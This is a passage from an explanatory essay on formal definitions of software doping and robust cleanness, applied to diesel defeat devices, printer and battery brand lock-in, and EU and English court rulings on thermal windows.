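For emissions, the anchored version is usually the better choice. The jump from 0.25 to 0.755 is an odd design, but the car stays about as clean at both positions as it was in the test. A Lipschitz bound over all inputs would also forbid sudden protective reactions far from the test, such as cutting the fuel when the engine overheats. Chaudhuri and colleagues recognise that many realistic programs are robust only in certain regions, and their definition can be restricted to such a region. A regulator could therefore require Lipschitz continuity only near the test cycle, which would rule out the jump but still allow emergency reactions.

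Control engineers have a related requirement called input-output stability. *A Notion of Robustness for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2013) formulates it for systems that combine software with physical processes. An input cost measures the strength of the disturbance, and an output cost measures how far the system is from its desired behaviour. If the input cost is zero, the output cost must be zero too, and bounded disturbances may cause only bounded deviations.

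Biewer and colleagues explain that they did not use notions of this kind because stability means that outputs settle after a temporary disturbance, and engineers establish it from a model of the system. A driver who goes 10 km/h faster than the test cycle is not a disturbance, and the inspector has no model.

Another difficulty is that the doped toy controller would pass a test that only requires deviations to be bounded. Let the input cost be h, the amount by which the throttle exceeds 1, and the output cost be the amount by which NOx exceeds 0.5. The doped controller's output cost is h + h²/2, which is zero when h is zero and never more than 1.5. To catch it, the regulator would have to set a specific limit such as h/2, which again means choosing a tolerance.

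### Inputs with nothing in between

Two different throttle positions can be arbitrarily close together, but two different cartridge brands or file types cannot. If any two different inputs are at least some distance c > 0 apart, every function satisfies even uniform continuity, because inputs less than c apart must be identical and so have the same output.

1. For any ε > 0, choose δ = c. An input i′ with d_In(i, i′) < c can only be i itself.
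2. The outputs S(i) and S(i′) are then the same, so their distance is 0, which is less than ε.

The proof assumes nothing about S, so every program is uniformly continuous on such inputs. If the brand is part of the input and any two different brands are a distance of 1 apart, the doped printer is uniformly continuous.

The result changes if the brand is a separate parameter. For inputs far from the test, D'Argenio and colleagues' most general definition applies uniform continuity to any two parameters of interest. When i′ = i, there are still two brands to compare, and the distance between their outputs must be less than every positive ε, so it must be zero. For a printer, the clause that looks most lenient is therefore as strict as their first definition.

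Strictly speaking, the proof also applies to the car. If an engine controller records speed in steps of 0.1 km/h, two different recorded speeds are at least 0.1 km/h apart, and any software that works on them is continuous. Chaudhuri and colleagues avoid this by assuming infinitely precise numbers, which no computer has, so their proofs are about an idealised version of the program. Robust cleanness does not have this problem, because a κ_i of 15 km/h covers many recorded speeds.

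Lipschitz continuity can also apply to programs with discrete inputs. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe a program on whole numbers that adds 1 to x if x is positive and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The output rises fastest between x = 0 and x = 1, where it goes from 0 to 2, so the Lipschitz constant K is 2. The same program on real numbers jumps at 0 and has no Lipschitz constant. This difference complicates the proofs, because the easiest way to analyse a program on whole numbers is to treat them as real numbers.

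With only finitely many inputs, however, nearly every program has some Lipschitz constant. If the distance between two brands is 1, and the distance between a printed page and a warning lamp is also 1, the doped printer has a constant of 1. To catch it, a regulator must demand a smaller constant, which again means setting a tolerance.

### Equivalent inputs and counted differences

If a difference should not matter, the contract can set its distance to zero. The equivalence between printer inputs does this when it ignores the cartridge brand. Some different inputs are then less than c apart, so the proof above fails. Two compatible cartridges are closer than any δ, so even plain continuity requires the printer's outputs for them to be at distance zero. The doped printer violates this requirement and is therefore discontinuous.

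Where other differences matter a little, the contract can describe each input as a list of fields and count how many differ. This count is called the Hamming distance. Suppose a printer's input has three fields, file type, paper size and cartridge brand, and the standard inputs are ordinary files on A4 paper with any compatible cartridge. With κ_i = 1, the contract also covers an ordinary file on A5 paper, because only the paper size differs.

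Unfortunately, the tolerance also covers a file in the manufacturer's new format on A4 paper, so the extended printer counts as doped. Giving the fields different weights prevents this. If a new file type counts as 2, such a file is outside the tolerance.

Henzinger, Otop and Samanta (2014), in *Lipschitz Robustness of Finite-state Transducers*, use weights of this kind for machines that read one string of letters and write another. Each pair of letters has its own penalty, and the distance between two strings is the sum of the penalties over all positions. A machine is K-robust if the distance between any two outputs is at most K times the distance between their inputs.

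One of their machines turns aaaa into aaaa but baaa into bbbb. Changing only the first input letter changes every output letter, and because the string can be any length, no K is large enough. Volkswagen's acoustic condition had a similar effect, since one early deviation could change the rest of the trip.

Henzinger and colleagues can check K-robustness efficiently for a machine that writes exactly one letter for each letter it reads and has only one possible output for each input. Many controllers fit this description once engineers have rounded their measurements to finitely many values. The method looks for a pair of inputs for which the output distance exceeds K times the input distance. If the machine may write several letters or none at each step, no algorithm can decide in every case whether it is K-robust. The same is true if the machine writes one letter at a time but has several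 possible outputs, although some ways of comparing sets of outputs keep the problem solvable.

### Text

Comparing strings position by position works badly for text. "Print" and "sprint" differ in all six positions, counting the missing sixth letter of "print" as a difference. Their edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other, is only 1.

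However, edit distance counts character edits, which are a poor guide to changes in meaning. Suppose a program reads letters from suppliers and decides whether to pay them. Its standard input is "The payment is now due".

| Text | Edit distance from the standard input | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| The paymemt is now due | 1 | yes |
| The payment is not due | 1 | no |
| You have to pay today | more than 10 | yes |

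With κ_i = 1, a contract that requires the same decision for all covered texts would force the program to treat "now due" and "not due" alike. It would also leave the third sentence uncovered. A larger κ_i would cover that paraphrase, but also many sentences that mean something else. Counting whole words instead of characters does not solve the problem, because the second sentence is still 1 away and the third, which shares no word with the original, is 5 away.

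A contract can instead list the permitted substitutions. It might allow "payment" to become "invoice" and "due" to become "payable", and treat every other change as infinitely far away. Someone has to write the list and check each substitution in context, because "payable" can't replace "due" in "the train is due at noon". The list can also permit more texts than anyone could test. If each of ten words has four permitted replacements, there are 5¹⁰ versions, or almost ten million. Even so, a list is the only one of these methods that excludes "not due" while allowing a harmless rewording.

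### A guarantee for every nearby text

Even a small edit distance covers too many texts to try them all. "The payment is now due" has 22 characters. With an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, about 1,200 texts are one edit away, and several hundred thousand are within two. If the program sorts texts into two classes, a technique called randomised smoothing can give a guarantee for every text within the edit distance without trying each one.

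The program makes many copies of the text and deletes each character in each copy independently with probability p. It classifies each shortened copy and returns the majority label. If someone replaces one character in the original text, that character is deleted anyway in a share p of the copies, so the replacement can change at most a share 1 − p of the votes. The same bound holds for an inserted or deleted character, since the two texts become identical once the extra character is gone. After r edits, all the affected characters are missing from at least a share p^r of the copies, so the edits can change at most a share 1 − p^r of the votes.

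If the winning class has a share v of the votes, no text within edit distance r can get a different result as long as

v − (1 − p^r) > 1/2.

With p = 0.9 and v = 0.98, this holds up to r = 6, where the left side is 0.511. At r = 7 the left side is 0.458, so the guarantee no longer holds. Even a unanimous vote would not extend it, because 0.9⁷ is less than one half. With p = 0.99 and the same v, the guarantee reaches 65 edits, but the program then has to recognise a text from one character in a hundred. That might be possible for a long computer file, but not for a sentence. The program also has to estimate v from a limited number of copies, so there is a small probability that the guarantee is wrong.

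In the terms of a contract, such a guarantee is robust cleanness with the original text as the only standard input, κ_i = r and κ_o = 0. Its weakness comes from edit distance, which can be small between texts with opposite meanings. A program with a guarantee of even one edit for "The payment is now due" must give the same answer for "The payment is not due", so one of the two answers is wrong. The guarantee makes more sense where small edits are harmless, as with misspelt names and addresses.

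### Speed and gear together

Many products have inputs of both kinds. Barthe and colleagues foresaw this in 2016, when they wrote that distances might be continuous, discrete or "superpositions of both". The obvious way to combine them is a weighted sum. For a drive with speed v and a certain gear, one could use

d_In = |v − v′| + w · g,

where g is 0 if the gears are the same and 1 if they differ. When the second condition is temperature, a small change adds only a small distance. A gear is either the same or not, so the whole weight w comes into play at once.

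Suppose f permits 10 mg/km of extra NOx for each km/h of distance up to 15 km/h, and sets no limit on extra NOx at greater distances (these numbers are invented). The table shows what happens when a car drives at exactly the test speed but in a different gear.

| Weight w | Distance | Permitted NOx difference, mg/km | Speed difference still covered in the other gear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | up to 15 km/h |
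| 5 | 5 | 50 | up to 10 km/h |
| 14 | 14 | 140 | up to 1 km/h |
| 20 | 20 | no limit | none |

With a weight of 0, the gear must not affect NOx. A car that isn't programmed to cheat may well fail, because its engine turns faster in a lower gear. With a weight of 5, the manufacturer can program the car to emit 50 mg/km more whenever the gear differs from the one used in the test. The regulator allowed this increase for a car going 5 km/h faster, but the programmed car can emit the extra NOx at the same speed as in the test.

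A weight of 14 is worse. The switch may add 140 mg/km, and the contract covers the other gear only if the driver stays within 1 km/h of the test speed. Even the official test allows an error of 2 km/h, so an inspector could hardly ever prove a violation. With a weight of 20, the contract does not cover the other gear at all, and the car may turn off its exhaust cleaning as soon as the driver selects it.

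The timing of gear changes also causes problems. Suppose a contract uses robust cleanness with κ_i = 15 and w = 20, and the test prescribes when to change gear. A driver who changes gear one second late is 20 away from the test for that second. This is more than κ_i allows, so the car has no further obligation for the rest of the drive. A time tolerance would prevent this, as it does for late braking.

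A better contract sets separate limits for the same gear and for a different one. The definition of f-clean seems to rule this out, because f depends on a single number. But D'Argenio and colleagues allow f to be any function, so the distance can carry both pieces of information:

d_In = min(|v − v′|, 99) + 100 · g.

Distances below 100 mean the same gear, and distances from 100 upwards mean a different one. The regulator can keep the old limit of 10 mg/km per km/h for distances up to 15. For distances from 100 to 115, the limit could be 30 + 10 · (d − 100) mg/km, and everywhere else it is infinite. A car at the test speed in another gear may then emit up to 30 mg/km more than in the test, and the contract still covers speed differences of up to 15 km/h. The definition allows the limit to be infinite at a distance of 50 and only 30 mg/km at a distance of 100, although this looks odd. The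 regulator would have to find the figure of 30 by measuring how much the gear affects emissions in an honest engine.

A charger's brand needs no such measurement, because it should not matter as long as the charger follows the common standard. Suppose a standard charger delivers 2 amperes and κ_i is 0.5. If a different brand adds 1 to the distance, a rival's charger that delivers 2 amperes is outside the tolerance, and a phone that refuses every rival charger would count as clean. The contract should instead leave the brand out of the distance and make it a parameter of interest. The phone then has to treat a rival's charger at 2.4 amperes much as it treats its own at 2 amperes. At 4 amperes, it may refuse the rival's charger but accept its own, for which it may have a special fast-charging method.

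## Safety exceptions and inputs far from the test

A product sometimes has to change its behaviour to prevent harm. An overheating engine should cut its power even if this affects its emissions, and a battery should refuse a current that could set it on fire. D'Argenio and colleagues limit their tolerances because, beyond κ_i, safety may require something that the contract would otherwise forbid. But a manufacturer can describe almost any change of behaviour as a safety measure, and many carmakers defended their defeat devices this way.

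### The smart battery

D'Argenio and colleagues illustrate the limit with a smart battery that controls whether it accepts charge. The battery may reject a standard charger from another company if the current is higher than the tolerance allows, but accept the same current from a charger of its own brand, because the two can use a special protocol that makes ultra-fast charging safe.

Suppose, as before, that a standard charger delivers 2 amperes, κ_i is 0.5 and the charger's brand is a parameter of interest. Up to 2.5 amperes, the battery must treat all brands much alike. At 4 amperes the contract sets no limit, so a battery that meets this requirement but charges only from its own brand's charger at 4 amperes is still robustly clean.

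A battery that checks the charger's brand and rejects every rival charger above 2.5 amperes is also robustly clean. It does nothing for safety and forces anyone who wants fast charging to buy the manufacturer's charger. In ordinary use nobody can tell it from the protective battery, because only the manufacturer's chargers follow the protocol.

An experimenter can separate brand from protocol by building two chargers that aren't sold: a rival charger that follows the protocol, and an own-brand charger with the protocol switched off.

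| Charger delivering 4 amperes | Battery that checks the protocol | Battery that checks the brand |
|---|---|---|
| Own brand, with protocol | charges | charges |
| Own brand, without protocol | refuses | charges |
| Rival, with protocol | charges | refuses |
| Rival, without protocol | refuses | refuses |

The most informative result comes from the manufacturer's own charger without the protocol. If 4 amperes is dangerous without the protocol, it is just as dangerous from that charger.

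The experiment with the rival charger may be impossible if the protocol requires a secret key. There can be a good reason to require one, because a badly made charger might signal that it follows the protocol and then fail to respond to the battery's warnings. But the manufacturer could address that risk by testing rival chargers and giving keys to those that pass. If it refuses a key to every rival, however good the charger, safety doesn't explain the refusal.

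Where the manufacturer sets the limit is also evidence of its motive. If the battery's cells can safely take 3.8 amperes without any protocol, a limit of 2.5 amperes protects sales more than it protects the battery. The battery's response is evidence too. If it could draw 2 amperes from another manufacturer's powerful charger but refuses to charge at all, it does more than the danger requires. A manufacturer may have both motives, because it may need the protocol for safety and keep it secret for profit.

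### Standard, committed and anomalous inputs

So far, inputs beyond the tolerance have been free of any requirement. At the end of their 2017 paper, D'Argenio and colleagues propose a more general definition, Definition 22, which divides all inputs into three groups:

- Standard inputs (StdIn) are those on which the program has to work exactly as regulated, such as the emissions test.
- Committed inputs (Comm) are not standard but lie close to the standard ones. The manufacturer promises to keep the output within certain bounds, for example in reasonable driving on the road.
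- All other inputs are anomalous. D'Argenio and colleagues give the examples of climbing a steep mountain and speeding up on a motorway.

A program S is then clean if it meets three conditions for any two parameters of interest p and p′ and any inputs i and i′:

- Equality: if i is in StdIn, then S(p)(i) = S(p′)(i).
- Bound: if i is in StdIn and i′ is in Comm, then H(d_Out)(S(p)(i), S(p′)(i′)) ≤ f(d_In(i, i′)).
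- Continuity: for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, for every anomalous i′ and every i, if d_In(i, i′) < δ, then H(d_Out)(S(p)(i), S(p′)(i′)) < ε.

The contract has to specify Comm and f as well as the standard inputs, the distances and the parameters of interest, but it doesn't have to specify ε or δ. D'Argenio and colleagues mention that a contract could require a stronger form of continuity, such as a Lipschitz bound.

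Being able to use any set as Comm is an advantage of this definition. A regulator could commit the manufacturer to all drives between 0 and 35 °C and below 130 km/h without first converting degrees into km/h. The distance is needed only for the size of the permitted deviation. Standard inputs are also no longer compared with each other, so normal variation in emissions within the test can't by itself make a car count as doped.

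But the continuity condition adds little protection. In the toy emission controller, standard throttle positions go up to 1, committed ones go from 1 to 1.5, and f(d) = d/2. A manufacturer can program it to emit x/2 units of NOx at throttle x up to 1.5, as the clean controller does. Between 1.5 and 1.51, the NOx climbs steeply in a straight line from 0.75 to 1.14, and after that it follows the doped controller's curve, x²/2. This controller satisfies all three conditions, yet at full throttle it emits 2 units, twice as much as the clean one.

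### Too strict across brands

The same condition that this controller satisfies is much too strict when applied to different brands. It applies to any two parameters of interest, even when i and i′ are the same input. In that case, the outputs for the two brands must be at distance zero, as the section on continuous and discrete inputs showed.

The smart battery fails because it accepts an anomalous current of 4 amperes from one brand and refuses it from another. The extended printer fails too, because whether it prints a document in the new format depends on the cartridge. D'Argenio and colleagues present both products as legitimate and even label this printer "clean", so they can't have intended this result.

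One repair is to call these inputs committed and make f infinite for them. The bound then permits any output, and the continuity condition no longer applies. This works formally, but the inputs would be called committed although the manufacturer promises nothing about them and they may be very far from the standard inputs. Because f depends only on the distance, the contract must also give these inputs distances that no ordinary committed input has.

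Another repair is to apply the continuity condition to one brand at a time, by replacing p′ with p. The condition then allows the battery to treat brands differently at 4 amperes. But it also allows this for the battery that only checks the brand, so this version can't detect lock-in far from the standard inputs.

A better repair is for the contract to make the protocol part of the input. Then "4 amperes with the protocol" and "4 amperes without it" are different inputs, and the brand should make no difference to either. A battery that charges from any charger that follows the protocol passes the comparison between brands, and a battery that checks the brand fails, as in the experiment. The printer contract can likewise include in the input whether the cartridge supports the new format. This test is meaningful only if rivals have access to the protocol. If a secret key excludes all of them,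 no rival charger can supply the input that would expose the lock-in.

### Can an emergency shutdown be continuous?

The battery still has to stop charging at some current, and the continuity condition makes this difficult as well. Suppose a switch connects the battery to the charger. Its output is either closed or open, and the distance between the two is 1. The battery charges at 2.5 amperes, the highest committed current, and every higher current is anomalous.

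1. Choose ε = 1/2. There must be some δ such that two currents less than δ apart put the switch in the same position, as long as at least one of them is anomalous.
2. Start at 2.5 amperes, where the switch is closed, and increase the current in steps smaller than δ. The switch can't change at any step.
3. Any current can be reached in this way, so the switch stays closed at 4 amperes, and at 40.

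In the idealised model, the condition taken literally therefore forbids every emergency shutdown that works by a switch, even a sensible one. The real device digitises its measurements, so two different readings are never arbitrarily close, and the condition allows any jump between different currents, including any shutdown.

A product that can regulate its output can instead reduce it gradually. An engine might lower its power step by step as the coolant heats up. But the reduction has to begin before the danger does. If the coolant becomes dangerous at 120 °C and the reduction starts at 105 °C, the engine departs from its normal behaviour over a 15-degree range in which nothing is wrong. Some dangers, such as a fire or a burst fuel line, leave no time for a gradual response.

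Writing the shutdown into the contract as an explicit exception is safer than relying on continuity. The contract must then state what the danger is and how far the exception extends. European courts have spent years on these questions.

### The engine-protection exception

Article 3(10) of EU Regulation 715/2007 defines a defeat device as "any element of design" that senses temperature, speed or any other parameter to switch or adjust any part of the emission control system. To qualify, the element must also make that system less effective in conditions that "may reasonably be expected to be encountered in normal vehicle operation and use". The Court of Justice of the European Union quotes the definition in full in *GSMB Invest* (2022).

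Article 5(2) prohibits defeat devices, with three exceptions. A device is lawful if the car needs it both to protect the engine "against damage or accident" and to run safely. It is also lawful if it functions only as much as is needed to start the engine, or if the official test substantially includes the conditions in which it operates.

These rules resemble Definition 22. The test supplies the standard inputs, and normal driving conditions are the committed ones. The prohibition doesn't apply outside normal conditions, so the law doesn't even require continuity there. Within normal conditions the prohibition applies, but the law sets no tolerance.

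The US definition, in Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations, describes normal driving in almost the same words. Its exception is wider because it covers protection of the vehicle, not just the engine, and doesn't separately require that the device be needed for safe operation. But a manufacturer applying for a US certificate has to list every such device and explain what it senses and why it is justified. The EU introduced a comparable duty in 2016, after the Volkswagen scandal.

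### Thermal windows

Most of the European litigation concerns thermal windows, the ranges of outside temperature within which a car cleans its exhaust fully. Outside this range, the software usually feeds less exhaust gas back into the engine, so the engine produces more NOx. Manufacturers argue that in the cold, moisture and soot from the recirculated gas can leave deposits that clog the valve and cooler it passes through.

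In December 2020, the Court of Justice ruled on software that improved a car's exhaust cleaning during approval tests. The manufacturer could not justify the software by arguing that it reduced engine wear or fouling (CJEU press release, *Ein Hersteller darf keine Abschalteinrichtung einbauen*, 2020). To be justified, such a device must protect against sudden and exceptional damage, and the risk must be immediate and create a concrete danger while the car is being driven (Petitjean, *Court says tampering with vehicle emission control systems is illegal*).

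The court reasoned that clogging and ageing are foreseeable results of normal use, whereas an accident is sudden and unforeseen. If ordinary wear counted as damage, a manufacturer could justify switching off the exhaust cleaning in almost any car, because the cleaning causes some of that wear.

The judgment of July 2022 dealt with a thermal window in a Volkswagen Caddy that the company GSMB Invest had bought in 2011. The car had the type of engine at the centre of the scandal, and Volkswagen updated the car's software in 2017. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the updated car cleaned its exhaust fully only between 15 and 33 °C and below 1,000 metres. Outside those limits, exhaust gas recirculation fell linearly to zero.

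The official test took place between 20 and 30 °C, so the window extended a few degrees beyond the test range at both ends. Because the reduction outside the window was gradual, the software could satisfy the continuity condition of Definition 22.

The CJEU held that this was a defeat device, because lower temperatures and higher roads are part of normal driving in the EU. It then made the exception for engine protection very narrow:

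- The device must be necessary both to protect the engine and for safe operation. The recirculation valve, its cooler and the particulate filter are not part of the engine, so protecting them is not enough. If one of them fails, the failure must put the engine at immediate risk and endanger the moving car.
- When the authority approved the car or the device, no other technical solution can have been available to avoid that risk.
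- A device that operates for most of the year under normal driving conditions can never qualify, even if it does protect the engine.

The limit on frequency has no equivalent in the definitions of D'Argenio and colleagues. A distance measures how much a condition differs from the test, not how often it occurs. A drive at 5 °C is equally far from the test in Seville and in Helsinki, but it is much more common in Helsinki. To apply the court's rule, someone has to combine the contract with data on weather and driving.

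The car dealer in the case, Auto Krainer, disputed the figures. It said that the software measured the air entering the engine, which is about 5 degrees warmer than the air outside. By its account, recirculation was complete down to 10 °C outside, fell to half at 2.5 °C and reached zero only at −5 °C. The dealer also argued that the window covered ordinary weather, because the average temperature in Germany is 10.4 °C. But with an average so close to 10 °C, it is colder than that for roughly half the year.

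A later ruling concerned another update for the same type of engine. The software reduced recirculation to 85 per cent between 11 and −9 °C and switched it off below −9 °C. The Court of Justice held that the 15 per cent reduction was enough to make the software a defeat device. It also rejected high research costs, expensive technology and more frequent maintenance as justifications. In contract terms, the output tolerance for the effectiveness of exhaust cleaning is zero.

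National courts followed these rulings. Austria's Supreme Court held that a thermal window active for most of the year there was unlawful even if the engine needed it for protection. In August 2025, the Court of Justice addressed buyers' compensation for unlawful devices. Agence Europe's *Court of Justice of European Union interprets right to compensation* reports that courts may limit this compensation, provided that it still adequately makes up for the buyer's loss.

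### The manufacturers' case

In England, about 1.6 million diesel car owners have brought claims against sixteen manufacturers. The trial examined roughly 40 alleged defeat devices in sample cars from Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën and Renault-Nissan. *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others* (Cockerill, 2026), the judgment of 10 July 2026, describes the manufacturers' arguments in detail.

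Their engineering argument is that no setting is best for every pollutant. Recirculating more exhaust gas lowers NOx, but it also makes combustion less efficient and raises fuel consumption, carbon dioxide and soot. The best compromise changes with temperature and load, so an engine that always used the setting from the test could pollute more in other ways. This is a good reason for some variation, but it doesn't explain why a particular window should end just outside the test conditions.

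The manufacturers also argued that the rule was too strict. On the claimants' reading, a device would be unlawful even if it reduced recirculation by a fraction of a percentage point, for a moment or two, and only at −10 °C. Cockerill concluded that this reading would ban all or nearly all Euro 5 and Euro 6 diesels. The manufacturers described a hypothetical "dream car" that keeps its NOx control at its peak in all reasonable conditions. This argument is strong, because no real machine can meet an output tolerance of zero over a wide range of inputs.

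However, some manufacturers went almost as far in the other direction, with a reading that would let them do nearly anything they liked once the car had passed the test. That amounts to an input tolerance of zero, which would make Volkswagen's original software acceptable.

### The English ruling of 2026

Cockerill largely sided with the manufacturers. Under her reading, a defeat device must sense test conditions or their boundary, and its purpose must be to make the exhaust cleaning work better when it senses a test. Reduced cleaning in ordinary driving is not enough. The High Court's official summary, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), states that the system must be intended to behave differently when it senses a test.

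British courts have to follow rulings that the Court of Justice made before the end of 2020, but not later ones. The December 2020 ruling came two weeks before that cutoff, so it bound Cockerill. She found that it answered only a narrow question, about devices that detect the test, and did not settle whether thermal windows are defeat devices.

She declined to follow the 2022 ruling because she found errors in it. The parties in that case had agreed that driving below 15 °C and above 1,000 metres was normal, but the English court heard extensive expert evidence about this. The ruling also treated the emission limits as applying outside the test, but all sides in the English case agreed that they did not for these cars. It also relied on a rule about cold starts at −7 °C to show that the limits applied in the cold, although diesel cars are exempt from the emissions test at that temperature.

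The criticism about cold starts is weaker than the others, because the Court of Justice had quoted the exemption and the same rule requires makers of diesel cars to show that their NOx aftertreatment warms up within 400 seconds of a start at −7 °C. But that requirement concerns equipment further down the exhaust, not the recirculation system in the Caddy.

| Question | CJEU, 2022 | Cockerill, 2026 |
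|---|---|---|
| Which devices count? | Those that reduce exhaust cleaning in normal conditions | Those meant to improve exhaust cleaning when they sense the test or its boundary |
| What is normal? | Usual driving conditions in the EU, including below 15 °C and above 1,000 metres | 3 to 30 °C, up to 600 metres, and up to 95 per cent of the car's range of torque and engine speed |
| What justifies an exception? | An immediate risk to the engine that endangers the moving car | The same kind of risk to the engine; also safety, including that of other road users |

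Only two of the devices met Cockerill's definition. Constable (2026) summarises how they worked in a follow-up judgment, *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others*. The Mercedes device affected engine cooling. It checked whether air temperature, oil temperature and air pressure matched test conditions, and a timer let it run slightly longer than the test cycle. Mercedes' expert had no credible explanation for this, and the company had removed the device with an update in December 2015. A tester who drives the cycle twice in a row, as Biewer and colleagues did with their Nissan van, would still be driving when such a timer ran out.

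The Peugeot-Citroën device split each main injection of fuel in two. Its primary purpose was to reduce noise and soot, which is legitimate. But the seven conditions that activated it all coincided with the motorway part of the test, and in a road test it ran for only one second. The benefit did not make the device acceptable, because it occurred almost only during the test.

Barthe and colleagues removed intention from their definition of doping because an outsider can't observe it. The English reading restores it, although Cockerill inferred intention largely from behaviour: when the device switched on, how long it ran and whether any engineering reason fitted that pattern. The same reasoning would help with the smart battery, where a limit that depends more on the brand than on the danger is evidence of lock-in, even without an internal memo.

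The choice of definition decided most of the case. Cockerill also recorded what she would have found under the wider reading. By the claimants' count, 12 of the 20 sample cars would then have contained a prohibited device. Many other allegations would still have failed, some because the device worked only outside her range of normal conditions and others because nobody had proved that it made the exhaust cleaning less effective. The tests were hard to interpret, and no method of isolating the effect of a single device was entirely satisfactory.

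In August 2026 Constable refused to postpone the damages trial against Mercedes, due to start in October, but paused the cases against the other lead manufacturers. The claimants' lawyers said they would ask the Court of Appeal directly for permission to appeal, according to Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026). Martyn Day, a senior partner at that firm, complains in Legal Futures' *Appeal in offing after Dieselgate ruling goes largely for car makers* that Great Britain could become the only significant place in Europe that permits such devices. Mercedes and Stellantis, which owns Peugeot-Citroën, were also considering appeals, according to Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026).

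### Conditions for an acceptable exception

The European and English courts disagree about what a defeat device is, but their reasoning still suggests what a contract should require of a safety exception. The manufacturer should declare the exception in advance, and it should be necessary, rare and no wider than the hazard.

A manufacturer has to declare the inputs that trigger the exception, the change in behaviour and the hazard. An inspector can then test just outside the declared range, where the product should still behave normally. Manufacturers may object that this reveals their engineering to competitors. They could declare the details to the regulator in confidence, but then consumer groups and researchers could not use them.

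Necessity depends on what else the manufacturer could have done. The Court of Justice asks whether any other technical solution existed at the time of approval. This test can be harsh, since better equipment nearly always exists at some price, and Cockerill rejected the claimants' argument that Euro 5 cars had to use a range of alternative technologies. The question is easier for the battery, because if it can safely charge at 2 amperes from a foreign charger, blocking that charger altogether is unnecessary.

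An exception can be necessary but not rare, for example if cold air really does endanger a certain engine for half the year. The European rule doesn't allow such an exception, so the manufacturer has to improve the design or not sell the car. This makes sense if exceptions are meant for emergencies, because an engine that needs protection throughout the winter has a design problem. Rarity should also depend on how a person uses the product. If a battery won't charge from powerful foreign chargers, this may happen rarely across the whole market but every evening for someone who owns such a charger.

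An exception is wider than the hazard if it starts too early, changes the behaviour too much or lasts too long. Suppose that recirculated gas endangers the Caddy's engine only below −5 °C (an invented figure). On the dealer's account, the software began to reduce recirculation at 10 °C, 15 degrees above that threshold. A contract could instead allow a margin of 3 degrees for sensor errors and a smooth transition. Recirculation would then stay at its full level down to −2 °C and fall continuously to zero at −5 °C, so the car would keep its emissions low on most winter days.

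The exception should also end when the hazard does. Under robust cleanness, once a car's inputs leave the tolerance, its behaviour is unconstrained for the rest of the trip. A minute on a cold mountain pass could therefore excuse an hour of abnormal behaviour in a warm valley. A contract should require normal behaviour to resume within a stated time after the temperature rises, long enough for the engine to recover.

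A manufacturer and an inspector may disagree about any of these conditions, so it matters who bears the burden of proof. Cockerill placed it on the manufacturer for exceptions, and the highest civil courts in Germany and Austria take much the same view. This is reasonable because an outsider can measure that a car emits more NOx at 5 °C, but only the manufacturer has the data to show what would have happened to the engine otherwise.

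## Proving and testing that a system is clean

Anyone who can read a product's code can try to prove that the product is clean on every input, including inputs nobody would think to test. Consumer groups, and often regulators, have only the finished product, so they have to operate it and look for an input on which it breaks the contract.

### Running two copies of a program

Most methods for verifying programs prove properties of single runs, but cleanness is defined by comparing two runs. D'Argenio and colleagues therefore use self-composition, a technique that two of them helped develop in 2004 to prove that programs don't leak secrets. They copy the program, rename every variable in the copy so that the two don't interfere, and run the copy after the original. A comparison between two runs of the original program then becomes a property of a single run of the combined program, which ordinary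 methods can verify.

For the clean toy controller, the longer program has four lines:

1. dose := x²
2. NOx := x³ / (2 · dose)
3. dose′ := x′²
4. NOx′ := x′³ / (2 · dose′)

Let x be a standard throttle position and x′ any position. Under the contract f(d) = d/2, the NOx values for x and x′ may differ by at most Y = |x − x′|/2. D'Argenio and colleagues fix Y before the program starts, because the program may overwrite its inputs. They then work backwards from the desired result to the weakest precondition, which is the least that must be true at the start for the program to finish with that result.

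- After line 4, |NOx − NOx′| ≤ Y has to hold.
- Line 4 calculates NOx′, so before it |NOx − x′³/(2 · dose′)| ≤ Y has to hold.
- Line 3 sets dose′ to x′², which simplifies the condition to |NOx − x′/2| ≤ Y.
- Lines 2 and 1 do the same for the original, which leaves |x/2 − x′/2| ≤ Y.

The left side of the last condition equals Y, so the condition is always true. This proves that the controller is f-clean at all of the infinitely many throttle positions.

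The doped controller contains a branch, so the calculation splits into cases. If x′ is also on the test, the condition is the same as before. If x′ is above 1, the condition becomes |x − x′²|/2 ≤ |x − x′|/2. At x = 1 and x′ = 1.5, the left side is 0.625 and the right side is 0.25. The proof therefore fails, and the failing case shows where the controller breaks the contract.

The weakest precondition also requires the program to finish. D'Argenio and colleagues check the two copies in both orders, so that if either run finishes, the other must finish too. A printer that prints with its maker's cartridge but freezes with a rival's compatible one therefore counts as doped.

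In this form, the method covers only programs that have one output per input and don't run indefinitely. Loops make the proof harder, because the precondition has to allow for every possible number of iterations. The toy program also contains the formula for NOx, but real engine software calculates a dose, and the NOx then depends on combustion and chemistry. Proving that a real car is clean would require a trustworthy model of the engine as well as the code.

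### A logic for comparing runs

For controllers that keep running, D'Argenio and colleagues use HyperLTL. It extends linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for stating, for example, that a condition holds at every step of a run. HyperLTL adds "for all runs" (∀) and "there exists a run" (∃), so that one formula can refer to several runs at once. For the toy controller, robust cleanness becomes

∀π₁ ∀π₂ ∃π₂′: StdIn(π₁) → [ G( t(π₂) = t(π₂′) ) ∧ ( (d_Out(n(π₁), n(π₂′)) ≤ κ_o) W (d_In(t(π₁), t(π₂′)) > κ_i) ) ].

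Here t is the throttle position and n is the NOx. G means "at every step". W, or "weak until", means that the condition on its left holds until the one on its right becomes true, which may never happen.

The formula requires that for any run π₁ on a standard input and any run π₂, there is a run π₂′ with the same inputs as π₂ whose NOx stays within κ_o of the NOx in π₁, at least until the throttle positions are more than κ_i apart. It uses π₂′ because the controller's NOx varies at random, so π₂ may differ from π₁ by more than κ_o even when another run with the same inputs would not.

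This formula forbids the controller from losing behaviour near the test. To forbid new behaviour too, D'Argenio and colleagues add a mirror-image formula, which requires a run with the same inputs as π₁ that matches π₂. For an f-clean controller, the part with W becomes G(d_Out ≤ f(d_In)). The formulas compare only current values. A distance can also cover a fixed number of past steps, but the model then has to store those steps and grows exponentially.

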